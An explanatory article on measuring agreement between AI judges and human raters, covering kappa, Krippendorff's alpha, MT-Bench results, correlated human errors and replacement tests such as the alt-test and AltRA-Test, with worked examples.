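# Should human labels remain the reference standard when AI judges match or exceed human agreement?

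## Human labels, AI judges and how agreement is measured

An AI judge is a language model that rates or compares the outputs of other language models in place of a human rater. Developers use AI judges because most chatbot requests have no answer key. A program can check a sum, but not whether one travel article is better than another. People used to do this work. The usual result is a preference label, which records which of two responses to the same request a rater judged better.

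*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the use of large language models (LLMs) as judges its common name and compared their judgments with those of humans on a large scale. The AI judges either compared two answers, picking the better one or declaring a tie, or scored a single answer. For mathematics, they could also be given a worked solution. The human labels included about 3,000 votes from 58 raters, mostly graduate students, on answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. The rest came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and voted for the reply they preferred, casting about 30,000 votes in the first month. OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with the MT-Bench raters more often than the raters agreed with each other, 85% against 81%.

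### Three jobs for human labels

Human labels help to train models, to rank them and to validate the judges that grade them.

Training comes first in the life of a model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a standard method for turning a language model into an assistant, and it begins with a large set of preference labels. Developers use the labels to fit a reward model, a second network that gives any response a single score. In the common version one formula ties the scores to the labels:

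probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%, and if A leads by one point, it is about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the raters' choices, and the assistant then learns to produce responses that score highly. If the raters were consistently biased toward long or flattering answers, the assistant is likely to learn that bias.

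Labels also rank finished models. On Chatbot Arena a model's standing depends on how often voters prefer its replies to those of its rivals.

The third job is validation. Before a developer lets an AI judge grade thousands of outputs, somebody has to check whether its grades are any good, normally by comparing them with human labels on a sample. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, states that because the judges are imperfect, researchers should assess their reliability by how well they match human annotators. AI judges can take over much of the labelling for training and ranking at a small part of the cost, but the choice of standard matters most in validation because a judge cannot validate itself.

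### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement, the simplest measure of how well two raters match, is the share of items to which they give the same label. In *Reliability without Validity*, a study of 21 AI judges, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) observe that the established tests of judges still use it as their headline measure. But raters sometimes agree by luck. Two people who flip coins to decide which of two responses is better will agree half the time.

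Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they usually do. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to understand through disagreement. In their example, two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. They disagree on 15% of the traces and would disagree on 48% by chance. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement, which here is 1 − 0.31, or 0.69.

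Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, which is nearly always present, so it is normally lower than raw agreement. A gap between the two does not in itself indicate a problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59, and attributes the gap to one dominant category. But with two equally common labels, raw agreement of 0.80 would already give a kappa of 0.60, so a dominant category isn't needed to explain the gap.

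Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha calculates the disagreement expected by chance from the pooled labels of all the raters. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) point out in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* that alpha can also handle missing labels and numerical scales as well as plain categories. Handling missing labels is useful in annotation projects, where few raters see every item.

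### When one label is rare

Suppose a human and an AI judge each mark 100 chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. The table shows two possible outcomes. The counts come from a medical statistics paper, *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014), and the chatbot setting is only an illustration.

| | Labels in balance | "Unsafe" is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark the reply safe | 40 | 80 |
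| Human safe, judge unsafe | 9 | 10 |
| Human unsafe, judge safe | 6 | 5 |
| Both mark the reply unsafe | 45 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 78% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.32 |

In the right-hand column, the human marks 90 replies safe and the judge marks 85. By chance alone, both would choose "safe" on 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the replies and "unsafe" on 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%, for a total of 78%. The observed agreement of 85% is 7 points above chance, out of a possible 22, which gives 7/22, or 0.32. In the left-hand column, chance agreement is only 50%, so the same 85% gives 35/50, or 0.70. Alpha rounds to the same two values.

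Raw agreement makes the second result look better than it is. The judge caught five of the ten replies that the human labeled unsafe. A judge that labeled every reply "safe" would agree with the human on 90 of the 100 replies, five more than the real judge did, but its kappa would be zero.

Skewed labels are common in safety evaluation, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) notes, and they also occur in other fields. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean, all doctoral students, each labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Pairs of them agreed on 88% of the texts when judging whether a text concerned fiscal policy, and alpha was 0.73. They agreed on 90% when judging whether a text raised commercial issues, a label that applied to fewer than 14% of the texts, but alpha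 was 0.37.

But the corrected measures fall as a label becomes rarer, even if the rater is just as accurate. If a rater mislabels 5% of the safe replies and 5% of the unsafe ones, kappa against the true labels is 0.90 when half the replies are unsafe and 0.41 when 2% are. A widely used scale counts anything above 0.6 as "substantial" agreement, and Zapf and colleagues rightly warn against carrying such cut-offs from one dataset to another. Readers therefore need to see raw agreement and the frequency of each label alongside kappa or alpha.

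The figures being compared should also cover the same items. Norman and colleagues report that the judge with the highest kappa of the 21 they tested on MT-Bench had a kappa of only 0.51, despite raw agreement of 85%. They treat the gap as a sign that raw agreement overstates how well judges perform. But their raw figure excludes items whose human label was a tie, while their kappa seems to include them. Without ties, and with each response winning about half the time, 85% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.70, so part of the gap probably comes from the ties.

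### Reference standard, majority label and latent truth

Kappa is symmetrical, so swapping the human and the judge doesn't change it. Scoring a rater, by contrast, requires a researcher to treat one set of labels as correct, and those labels are the reference standard. Shankar and Bangdiwala note that agreement with a gold standard is often called validity, and agreement with another rater reliability. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) uses this distinction to argue that, when the truth is known, researchers should choose a judge by its accuracy rather than by measures of consistency between raters.

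The true label is usually unknown, so researchers build a reference from several people's labels. The most common reference is the majority label, the one most human raters chose for an item. *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in chatbots, reports how well its AI judge matches the human majority vote. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) uses a human consensus to assess replies to users who show signs of psychosis, and its three AI judges reach kappas of 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75 against that consensus. A majority vote cancels many careless errors, but it also gives an item the same label whether the raters split three to two or agreed unanimously.

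A majority can be wrong too, which leads to the idea of a latent truth, a correct label that nobody observes and that every rater, human or AI, reports with some error. The idea comes from test theory, which, as Vanbelle and colleagues explain, treats an observed score as the sum of a true score and a measurement error. When there are only two labels, the error becomes a probability of misclassification. A rater has some chance of marking an unsafe reply safe and another, possibly quite different, chance of marking a safe reply unsafe. Statisticians try to estimate these chances from repeated ratings of the same items. Researchers choose the reference standard, but they assume that each item has a latent truth, and for some items that assumption may be false.

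### Fact, codebook or preference

What makes a label correct depends on its target, and a label may have any of three.

A label may be meant to record a fact. One MT-Bench question gives the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2). The answer is 0, and any other answer is wrong even if every rater likes it. JudgeBench, another test set for AI judges, has labels for this kind of correctness.

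The target may be the correct application of written instructions, which researchers call a codebook. For example, a rater might decide whether a post meets the criteria for hate speech in a company's guidelines. A rater who disagrees with the guidelines can still apply them correctly. Where the guidelines cover a case, they and the post determine the right label.

The target may instead be a preference. MT-Bench also includes a prompt for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. Only people's wishes determine which of two such posts is better, so the answer depends on whose wishes count. The label is meant to record what those people want, though a rater can still misread a reply or click the wrong button.

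Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, showed how much agreement depends on what annotators are asked to judge. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. Its members agreed with each other on 73.9% of the posts, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.20. The second group received detailed guidelines and answered whether a post met the criteria for hate speech. Agreement in this group was 93.7%, with a kappa of 0.78. The control group answered the same question as the second group but received only a short definition, and its agreement was no higher than the first group's, at 72.5% with a kappa of 0.15. Because the groups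 were assigned at random, the difference in agreement can be attributed to the instructions.

Low agreement among humans can therefore mean different things. Röttger and colleagues argue that when annotators are given a codebook, low agreement points to careless annotators or inadequate guidelines, and the problem should be fixed. When the question is what people themselves think, the disagreement may be what the researcher set out to measure.

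Datasets seldom separate the three targets. MT-Bench collected the same kind of vote on the algebra question and on the Hawaii post, and a single agreement figure covers both. The dispute over AI judges depends on which target is meant, because who is wrong when a judge and a human differ is different for each target. Nakamura and colleagues point out that comparing a judge with human labels cannot by itself show whether the judge erred, the human erred, or the text and instructions allow both labels.

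These possibilities have led to three positions. The first is that human labels should remain the reference standard for AI judges. The second is that researchers should score both humans and AI judges against an estimate of the latent truth. The third is that many items have no single correct label, so no single label should serve as their reference.

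## What it shows when a judge exceeds human agreement

Some AI judges agree with human raters more often than the raters agree with each other, which has strengthened the case for no longer using human labels as the reference standard. Such a judge is sometimes better than a human, but whether higher agreement shows this depends on how the researchers counted agreement and why the humans disagreed.

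### GPT-4 and the MT-Bench raters

The best-known case is from 2023, when GPT-4 agreed with human raters on MT-Bench 85% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Each rater compared pairs of anonymous answers to at least 20 of the questions. The answers came from six models of very uneven quality, ranging from LLaMA-13B, a small model with no training as an assistant, to GPT-4 itself. Zheng and colleagues defined human agreement as the chance that two different randomly chosen raters give the same verdict on a random question. They compared GPT-4 with one randomly chosen rater, so the 85% measures its agreement with individuals, not with a majority.

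Both figures leave out ties. Language models often favour whichever answer comes first, so Zheng and colleagues asked for every verdict twice, with the answers in opposite order, and recorded a tie if GPT-4's two verdicts differed. The table gives the results for GPT-4 and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, on the first of the two questions in each conversation.

| | Agreement without ties | Agreement with ties | Comparisons left without ties |
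|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 81% | 63% | 66% |
| GPT-4 and a human | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| Claude-v1 and a human | 85% | 54% | 48% |

Without ties, Claude-v1 also exceeds human agreement by as much as GPT-4 does, yet it was a poor judge. When Zheng and colleagues gave it pairs of very similar answers and then swapped their order, it kept the same verdict only 24% of the time. Leaving out ties discarded more than half of its comparisons, presumably including most of those decided by the order of the answers. With ties counted, it agreed with humans nine percentage points less often than they agreed with each other.

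GPT-4's result is more robust, because GPT-4 kept about as many comparisons as the humans did and leads in both columns. But the lead is small, and it is based on 479 comparisons between humans and 859 between GPT-4 and a human. Even if all of these were independent, the margin of error on the four-point gap would be about four points either way. On the follow-up questions, GPT-4 led by 85% to 82% without ties and trailed by 66% to 67% with them. Overall, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen human rater about as often as another human did.

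The averages also cover very different items. GPT-4's agreement with humans ranged from about 70% when the two models being compared were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was far better, so a test with more lopsided pairs would have produced a higher figure. A good average can also hide a serious weakness. In a separate test of ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. When it was given a worked solution, that number fell to 3.

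### A re-analysis with the opposite result

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reanalyzed MT-Bench and found GPT-4 well below the human raters. On the 761 comparisons with at least two human labels, with "tie" treated as a label like any other, humans had an accuracy of 82.7% and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.478, while GPT-4 had 67.1% and 0.396. Qwen3-32B, the best of three newer models, also fell short of the humans, with 71.9% and 0.426.

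A gap of nearly 16 points in accuracy is hard to reconcile with Zheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 and the humans were almost level when ties counted. The likely cause is that Haldar and Hockenmaier measured accuracy against the human majority label, which can favour either the judge or the humans, depending on whose votes went into it.

Suppose each item has two possible labels, one of them correct. Each human chooses the correct label 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two humans then agree on 68% of items, because both are right on 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). A majority vote of three humans is more accurate than any one of them. It is right on 89.6% of items, which includes the 51.2% where all three are right and the 38.4% where exactly two are.

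If an AI judge is also right 80% of the time and errs independently, it is as accurate as one human. It matches the majority of the three humans when both are right (0.8 × 0.896 = 71.7%) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.104 = 2.1%), so on 73.8% of items. That is about six points above the 68% agreement between pairs of humans, because a majority contains fewer mistakes than one person's labels and any competent rater agrees with it more often. A researcher who compares the two figures will wrongly conclude that the judge is better than people.

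The opposite error inflates the humans' scores. If a researcher scores each of the three humans against a majority that includes that person's own vote, the person is marked wrong only when both of the others disagree with them. This happens on 16% of items, so the person scores 84%.

| Reference | Human | Equally accurate judge |
|---|---|---|
| One other human | 68% | 68% |
| Majority of three other humans | 73.8% | 73.8% |
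| Majority of three humans, one of them the human in question | 84% | 73.8% |

A held-out comparison avoids both errors. The researcher leaves out one human and scores that person and the judge against the same remaining humans. With four humans per item, the person and the judge in the example both score 73.8% against the majority of the other three. With three humans per item, the researcher can leave out each human in turn and compare that person and the judge with each of the remaining two. Both then score 68%. Replacement tests, which test statistically whether a judge can replace one rater, need the same kind of comparison.

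The accuracy figures in Haldar and Hockenmaier's *Rating Roulette* look like the last row of the table. Of the 761 comparisons, 599 had only two human votes. If the two voters agree, both match the majority, and if they split, there is no majority and each gets half the credit on average. So if two humans agree on a share *a* of the items, this method gives them a score of (1 + *a*) / 2. With ties counted, Zheng and colleagues found that humans agreed on 63% of first-turn questions and 67% of follow-ups, or 65% on average. The formula then gives a human score of 82.5%, close to the 82.7% that *Rating Roulette* reports. The match suggests that the raters' own votes counted towards the majority they were scored against. GPT-4 had no vote, so its 67.1% should probably be compared with a human figure nearer 65%.

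The difference in alpha needs another explanation, because alpha compares labels in pairs without taking a majority. Haldar and Hockenmaier used a version that counts a disagreement over the winner as worse than one between a win and a tie. On that measure, GPT-4 agreed with the humans less than they agreed with each other. On the same dataset, GPT-4's agreement with people can therefore be slightly higher than human agreement, about equal to it or somewhat lower, depending on how the researcher treats ties and near misses.

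### When more agreement does mean more accuracy

In the worked example, a perfect judge scores only 80% against one human who is right 80% of the time, because it disagrees whenever the human is wrong. Against the majority vote of three such humans, it scores 89.6%. A researcher who expected a good judge to score close to 100% would be counting its correct answers as errors wherever the human labels are wrong.

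Even so, the perfect judge's 80% is well above the 68% on which two humans agree. In general, if the judge is right with probability *j*, then:

agreement with one human = 0.8*j* + 0.2(1 − *j*) = 0.2 + 0.6*j*

This exceeds 68% only if *j* exceeds 80%. So if errors are independent and each item has a correct label, a judge that agrees with humans more often than humans agree with each other must be more accurate than they are. Zheng and colleagues' result would then be impressive. With two equally common labels, 81% agreement between humans implies that each is right about 89% of the time, and GPT-4's 85% agreement with a human implies that it is right about 94% of the time.

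But the same calculation also gives Claude-v1 94%, which is a good reason to distrust the calculation. One problem is that excluding ties left each judge with a different and easier set of items. Assuming independent errors is a larger problem, because it remains even when the comparison is fair.

### Results with newer judges

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison on a much larger scale in *Judge's Verdict*. Three trained annotators and 54 AI judges scored the same 1,994 answers to questions, most of which were about documents. Humans and judges alike had a reference answer and gave 1 if the response fully answered the question, 0.5 if it answered only part of the question, and 0 if it failed or contradicted the facts. The task was therefore to apply a marking scheme correctly, which leaves less room for taste than MT-Bench did.

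The average kappa between two human annotators was 0.801. Han and colleagues computed each judge's kappa with each of the three annotators and averaged the results, so no majority label distorts the comparison. They called four judges "super-consistent": Mixtral-8x22B at 0.813, Gemma-3-27B at 0.812, Llama-3-70B at 0.811 and Bagel-34B at 0.804. All four are open-weight models.

The name "super-consistent" suggests a sharper division between judges than the data support. Han and colleagues assigned it by z-score, the distance of a judge's average kappa from the human average, divided by the spread among the human pairs. A judge with a z-score above 1 is super-consistent, and one between −1 and 1 is "human-like". The spread is calculated from only three numbers, because three annotators make three pairs. GPT-4.5 is in the human-like group with a kappa of 0.806, higher than Bagel-34B's. If the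 threshold were 1.5, no judge would be super-consistent. At most, a few judges exceeded human agreement by about 0.01.

Han and colleagues offer two explanations for the pattern. The super-consistent judges may recognise the correct score more reliably than any one annotator because they don't make the slips that a tired or hurried person makes. Or they may follow the usual human answer and miss the subtleties over which people reasonably disagree. They state that their benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations, and propose tests on synthetic items whose correct answer is beyond doubt.

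In the full results, the chat version of GPT-5 had a kappa of only 0.720 with the annotators and GPT-4o had 0.728, both far below Mixtral-8x22B, an older and generally weaker model. If agreement with humans measured judging ability, Mixtral would be a much better judge than either. GPT-5's kappa may be low because it was too strict or too lenient, or because it flagged faults that the annotators missed.

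The gap is wider in *ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which asked AI agents to rebuild 1,000 figures from scientific papers as editable PowerPoint slides. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored every slide out of 100 with a fixed rubric, and human annotators compared pairs of slides without knowing which agent had made them. The human annotator preferred the higher-scoring slide in 72% of 2,990 comparisons, whereas independent annotators agreed with each other 59% of the time.

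The 72% excludes cases the human called a tie, and the 2,990 comparisons are only 70% of the valid human verdicts. Unless the 59% also excludes ties, the true gap is less than 13 points. Agreement again varied widely around the average. When GPT-5.4 scored two slides within two points of each other, its preference matched the human's 47% of the time, which is about chance. When the scores differed by ten points or more, it matched 87% of the time, or 91% when Fan and colleagues averaged the scores from three runs.

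The annotators and the judge also differed in a consistent direction. One way of building the slides gave better-looking results but replaced the connectors, the lines that stay attached to a box when someone moves it, with loose shapes. The annotators were told to weigh appearance and editability together and saw a summary of each slide's editable objects, but they still tended to reward appearance, while the rubric deducted points for the lost connectors. In four of the five pairings of a model with its software, the annotators ranked the better-looking method higher, and in two of those four the rubric scores placed it lower. GPT-5.4 could therefore match individual annotators more often than they matched each other and still differ from them as a group on what makes a slide good.

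Not every task produces such results. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (Camporese, Massacci and Gong, 2026) tested four leading models on 263 comments from people who had looked for security flaws in computer code. The models decided which of nine descriptions applied to each comment, such as whether it mentioned a possible exploit. The study used unpublished labels so that the models could not have seen them in training, and even showed the models the other annotators' decisions. Accuracy was above 75%, but correcting for chance cut it to about half that value, because most descriptions apply to few comments. Clear definitions helped, though unevenly, and the models still could not reliably replace an annotator.

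In Camporese and colleagues' study, a second person reviewed each annotator's labels instead of labelling the comments afresh, and a reviewer who has already seen a label may be inclined to accept it. The human agreement against which the models were compared may therefore have been higher than two independent annotators would have reached. Any claim that judges match or exceed human agreement applies only to a particular task and group of people.

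### When humans make the same mistake

Human raters often make the same mistakes, so their errors can't be assumed to be independent. A confident answer with a subtle flaw will mislead many of them, as will a long answer that looks thorough. When several raters make the same mistake, their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

A second worked example shows how this affects the comparison. Again, each item has one correct label out of two. On the 80% of items that are easy, each human errs with probability 0.1. On the other 20%, which are deceptive, each human errs with probability 0.7. Overall, humans are right 78% of the time. Two humans agree on 82% of the easy items (0.9² + 0.1²) and 58% of the deceptive ones (0.3² + 0.7²), or 77.2% of all items.

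An AI judge that is always correct would agree with a human whenever the human is right, which is 78% of the time. An imitator, a judge that has learned to predict the most common human answer, would be right on every easy item and wrong on every deceptive one, so its accuracy would be 80%. But it would agree with a human on 90% of the easy items and 70% of the deceptive ones, or 86% overall.

Both judges exceed human agreement, the perfect judge by less than a point and the imitator by almost nine. A researcher who ranks judges by agreement with human labels will therefore choose the imitator, which is wrong on one item in five, over the perfect judge.

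Adding more human labels doesn't help. The table shows the same comparison with larger groups of raters, always holding out the human whose score is in the top row.

| | Correct labels | Agreement with one human | Agreement with majority of three | Agreement with majority of very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out human | 78% | 77.2% | 82.5% | 86% |
| Perfect judge | 100% | 78% | 82.1% | 80% |
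| Imitator | 80% | 86% | 93.4% | 100% |

When the reference is a majority vote of three people, the perfect judge's score drops just below an ordinary human's. With a very large panel, it falls six points below the human's, while the imitator scores perfectly. Voting removes independent errors, but most voters are wrong on the deceptive items, so a larger panel is more likely to choose the wrong label. Comparing the judge with a held-out human doesn't prevent this, because that human shares the panel's mistakes.

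Even the perfect judge may not exceed human agreement. If the share of deceptive items rises from 20% to 25%, two humans agree on 76% of items and the perfect judge agrees with a human on 75%, so it would fall short of human level by the usual test.

The researcher could not tell from the agreement figures that the humans' errors were correlated. Assuming independent errors, the researcher would estimate from the 77.2% agreement that the humans were right 87% of the time, when the true figure is 78%. The same method would estimate the perfect judge's accuracy at 88% and the imitator's at 99%.

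The two explanations in *Judge's Verdict* correspond to these examples. A judge that filters out human slips resembles the perfect judge, and one that follows the usual answer resembles the imitator. Either can have a kappa above the human average. There is some reason to expect imitation, because developers train many of these models on human preference labels. Zheng and colleagues mention this training as a reason models make good stand-ins for human raters. It is a good reason if the judge is meant to predict raters' preferences, but if it is meant to determine facts, the same training may teach it the mistakes that raters share.

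Other evidence is harder to explain as imitation. In *ReFigBench*, GPT-5.4 went against the annotators' preference for good-looking slides, which a pure imitator would have copied. Some MT-Bench raters also changed their votes after reading GPT-4's reasons, so at least some of the disagreements probably came from human mistakes. Real judges are probably more accurate than people on some items but repeat common human errors on others. To tell these items apart, a researcher needs a source of correct answers other than the disputed labels.

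A judge that imitates the usual human answer is a bad judge only when the question has a correct answer that people can get wrong. For the blog post about Hawaii, the researcher wants to know what a group of people prefer, and the group's usual answer is close to that. A judge that predicts this answer 86% of the time is therefore a better guide to the group than one more member would be. The same agreement figure can justify using a judge to predict preferences without showing whether it can check facts.

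### Is human agreement a ceiling?

The examples show that a judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other, although researchers often treat human–human agreement as the highest score a judge could reach. When two humans disagree, the reason may be a mistake by either of them. When a judge that makes no mistakes is compared with one of those humans, only that person's mistakes can lower the agreement, so it can be higher than the agreement between the two humans.

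A judge can agree with individual raters more often than they agree with each other, up to the limit reached by always giving the most common human label for each item. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that human–human agreement may be a low estimate. But the measure isn't biased against humans, since a fourth person from the same group would on average agree with the three as often as they agree with each other. The judge does better because it always gives the majority label, which a typical person doesn't.

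To estimate the ceiling, Zheng and colleagues measured how often a human matches the human majority, and got 90% for first-turn questions without ties. That figure is almost certainly too high. It equals (1 + *a*) / 2, where *a* is the 81% rate at which two humans agree, so the majority seems to include each rater's own vote, as it does in the accuracy figures in *Rating Roulette*.

The 81% agreement between raters implies a better range, 81% to 89%, for how often the best possible judge would match a rater. If people split about 89 to 11 on every item, two raters would agree 81% of the time and the best judge would match a rater 89% of the time. If people were instead unanimous on 62% of the items and evenly split on the rest, two raters would still agree 81% of the time, but no judge could match a rater more often than that. Any other pattern of votes that gives 81% agreement puts the ceiling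 between these two values. A judge can therefore exceed human agreement only on items where people lean one way without being unanimous, and two votes per item are too few to show how many such items there are.

This ceiling limits how well a judge can predict human labels, not how often it can be right. In the example with deceptive items, the ceiling was 86%. The imitator reached it even though one in five of its labels was wrong, while the perfect judge matched human labels only 78% of the time.

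Human agreement also depends heavily on who the raters are and how they work. Haldar and Hockenmaier examined SummEval, a set of news summaries that both experts and paid online workers had rated for qualities such as fluency and factual consistency. The experts' kappa was 0.41 in their first round of ratings, a little below the online workers' 0.49, but rose to 0.71 after a second round. Although the summaries were the same, a judge with a kappa of 0.6 would have exceeded expert agreement after the first round but not after the second.

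The choice of raters matters as much. On factual consistency, the experts' alpha with each other was 0.80, and the online workers' was about 0.5. The best AI judge reached 0.73 with the experts, which is below the experts' own agreement but well above the online workers'. A study with only one of these groups would have reported only one of these comparisons. The two groups hardly agreed with each other, with an alpha of at most 0.25 on any quality, so a judge could not have agreed closely with both.

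How often raters repeat their own verdicts would be a better guide to how much of their disagreement is noise. If they often reverse themselves on the same item, much of the disagreement between them is carelessness or indecision, and a more consistent judge could reasonably exceed it. If they repeat their verdicts but still differ from one another, they probably hold different views, and a judge that agrees with most of them shares the majority view. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured this consistency for three AI judges and found it low. Even the most consistent, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of the MT-Bench comparisons. They could not measure it for humans because none of the datasets they used had the same person rate an item twice.

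## The case for keeping human labels as the reference

When an AI judge agrees with human raters more often than they agree with each other, the result is hard to use as an argument for abandoning human labels. High agreement counts in the judge's favour only if the human labels are a fair guide to what is correct.

The case for keeping human labels as the reference depends on the difference between a rater and a standard, so it doesn't require raters to be careful. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, hold that human judgment defines the correct label where no independent check exists, as with the quality of a chatbot's reply. The standard is then the judgment a group of people converge on once their individual errors cancel out, and each rater reports it more or less accurately. An AI judge may report it more accurately than the average person does. That would be a good reason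 for a developer to use the judge instead, but the developer would have learned this by comparing both with other people.

The case for keeping human labels as the reference depends on evidence that raters converge on something, usually agreement well above chance between independent raters. It also needs a rule for deciding when an AI judge is good enough to replace a rater, and replacement tests provide one.

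### The alt-test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduced the best-known replacement test, the alt-test. It is a held-out comparison that ends in a statistical decision, and Calderon et al. recommend at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items. The researcher proceeds as follows.

1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, score the judge by the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label as it did, and score the left-out person in the same way. (For numerical ratings, the score depends on the distance from the others' ratings.)
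2. Compute two advantage probabilities. The judge's is the share of items on which it scored at least as well as the person, and the person's is the share on which they scored at least as well as the judge. A tie counts for both.
3. Subtract a margin, epsilon, from the person's advantage probability, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online.
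4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's probability is significantly higher than the person's reduced one. If it is, the judge "wins" against that person.
5. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. More tests mean more chances of a lucky win, so the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure holds the expected share of false wins among all declared wins to 5%.
6. Compute the winning rate, the share of annotators whom the judge beat. The judge passes if it is at least 0.5.

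Suppose a judge and a left-out person label 100 items. The judge is closer to the remaining annotators on 8 items, the person is closer on 12, and they tie on 80. Counting ties for both, the judge's advantage probability is 0.88 and the person's is 0.92. With an epsilon of 0.1, the judge wins only if it is significantly less than 10 points behind. It is 4 points behind, but the standard error is about 4.5 points, so the p-value is 0.09 and the judge doesn't win. With an epsilon of 0.2, the p-value falls below 0.001 and the judge wins.

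The same labels can therefore give opposite verdicts, and a judge can more easily beat someone whom the researcher classes as an expert. Calderon and colleagues justify this by cost, since experts are expensive and hard to find. That is a sensible reason to accept a slightly worse label, but it means that a judge can "win" while being worse than the person. When they varied epsilon for four models, almost none passed on any dataset with epsilon below 0.05, and almost all passed on nearly every dataset with epsilon above 0.3.

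They tested six models on ten datasets. The table shows how many passed when the models received only instructions, without worked examples.

| Dataset and task | Human annotators | Epsilon | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAX: how two words are related | 8 crowd workers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen: emotional support in replies to queer youth | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench: which conversation is better | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
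| Framing: how articles present climate change | 4 trained | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A: sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| SummEval: quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| 10K Prompts: quality of prompts | 13 trained | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S: star rating of a restaurant review | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Lesion: features of skin lesions in images | 6 trained | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
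| KiloGram: descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |

That makes 25 passes out of 56. When Calderon and colleagues added four worked examples to the instructions, two models also passed on SummEval, leaving MT-Bench as the only dataset where every model failed. That failure is surprising because GPT-4o matched the majority label on 68% of the items, while pairs of experts agreed on 66%. But most of those items had only two human labels, so leaving out one person left only one other as the reference. Calderon and colleagues consider the test less reliable with two annotators than with three.

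Averages over a dataset also hid large differences between its parts. On skin lesions, every model passed the test for features that depend on colour, but they struggled with shape, such as whether a border was irregular.

When most items have the same label, a model can pass the test by usually giving that label. On SummEval, Mistral-v3, a small open-weight model, passed on factual consistency with an advantage probability of 0.87, while the other models had about 0.45. Yet its ratings across the dataset correlated only 0.12 with the human ratings. The experts had given 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency, and Mistral also gave most of them the top score, so it often tied with the left-out expert. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always gave the top score would pass, and they propose giving more weight to items with rare labels.

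### AltRA-Test

The alt-test requires the same annotators to label many of the same items, which seldom happens when many people contribute a few votes each. Omar and colleagues collected 20 datasets, 11 of which did not meet the requirements of the earlier tests. Their AltRA-Test avoids the problem by comparing panels instead of individual annotators.

For each item, the researcher draws three human labels at random to form an all-human panel, then replaces one of them with the judge's label to form a mixed panel. Krippendorff's alpha, computed over all the items, measures how well each kind of panel agrees. The researcher repeats this several hundred times, each time drawing a new sample of items with replacement, a technique known as the bootstrap. The judge passes if the following figure is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions:

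alpha of mixed panels − alpha of all-human panels + margin

where

margin = 0.1 × (1 − alpha of all-human panels)

The judge may increase the panel's disagreement by up to a tenth, so the margin depends on the task. If the humans' alpha is 0.90, the mixed panels' alpha may be up to 0.01 lower, and if it is 0.60, up to 0.04 lower.

A panel of three contains three pairs of raters, and the judge belongs to two of them. If the judge uses each label about as often as the humans do, allowing a tenth more disagreement in the panel lets the judge disagree with a person up to 15% more often than two people disagree with each other. For instance, if two people differ on 20% of the items, the judge can differ from a person on up to 23%. The test gives the familiar comparison a sound statistical basis, but apart from the margin and the allowance for sampling error, it still checks whether judge–human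 agreement is at least as high as human–human agreement.

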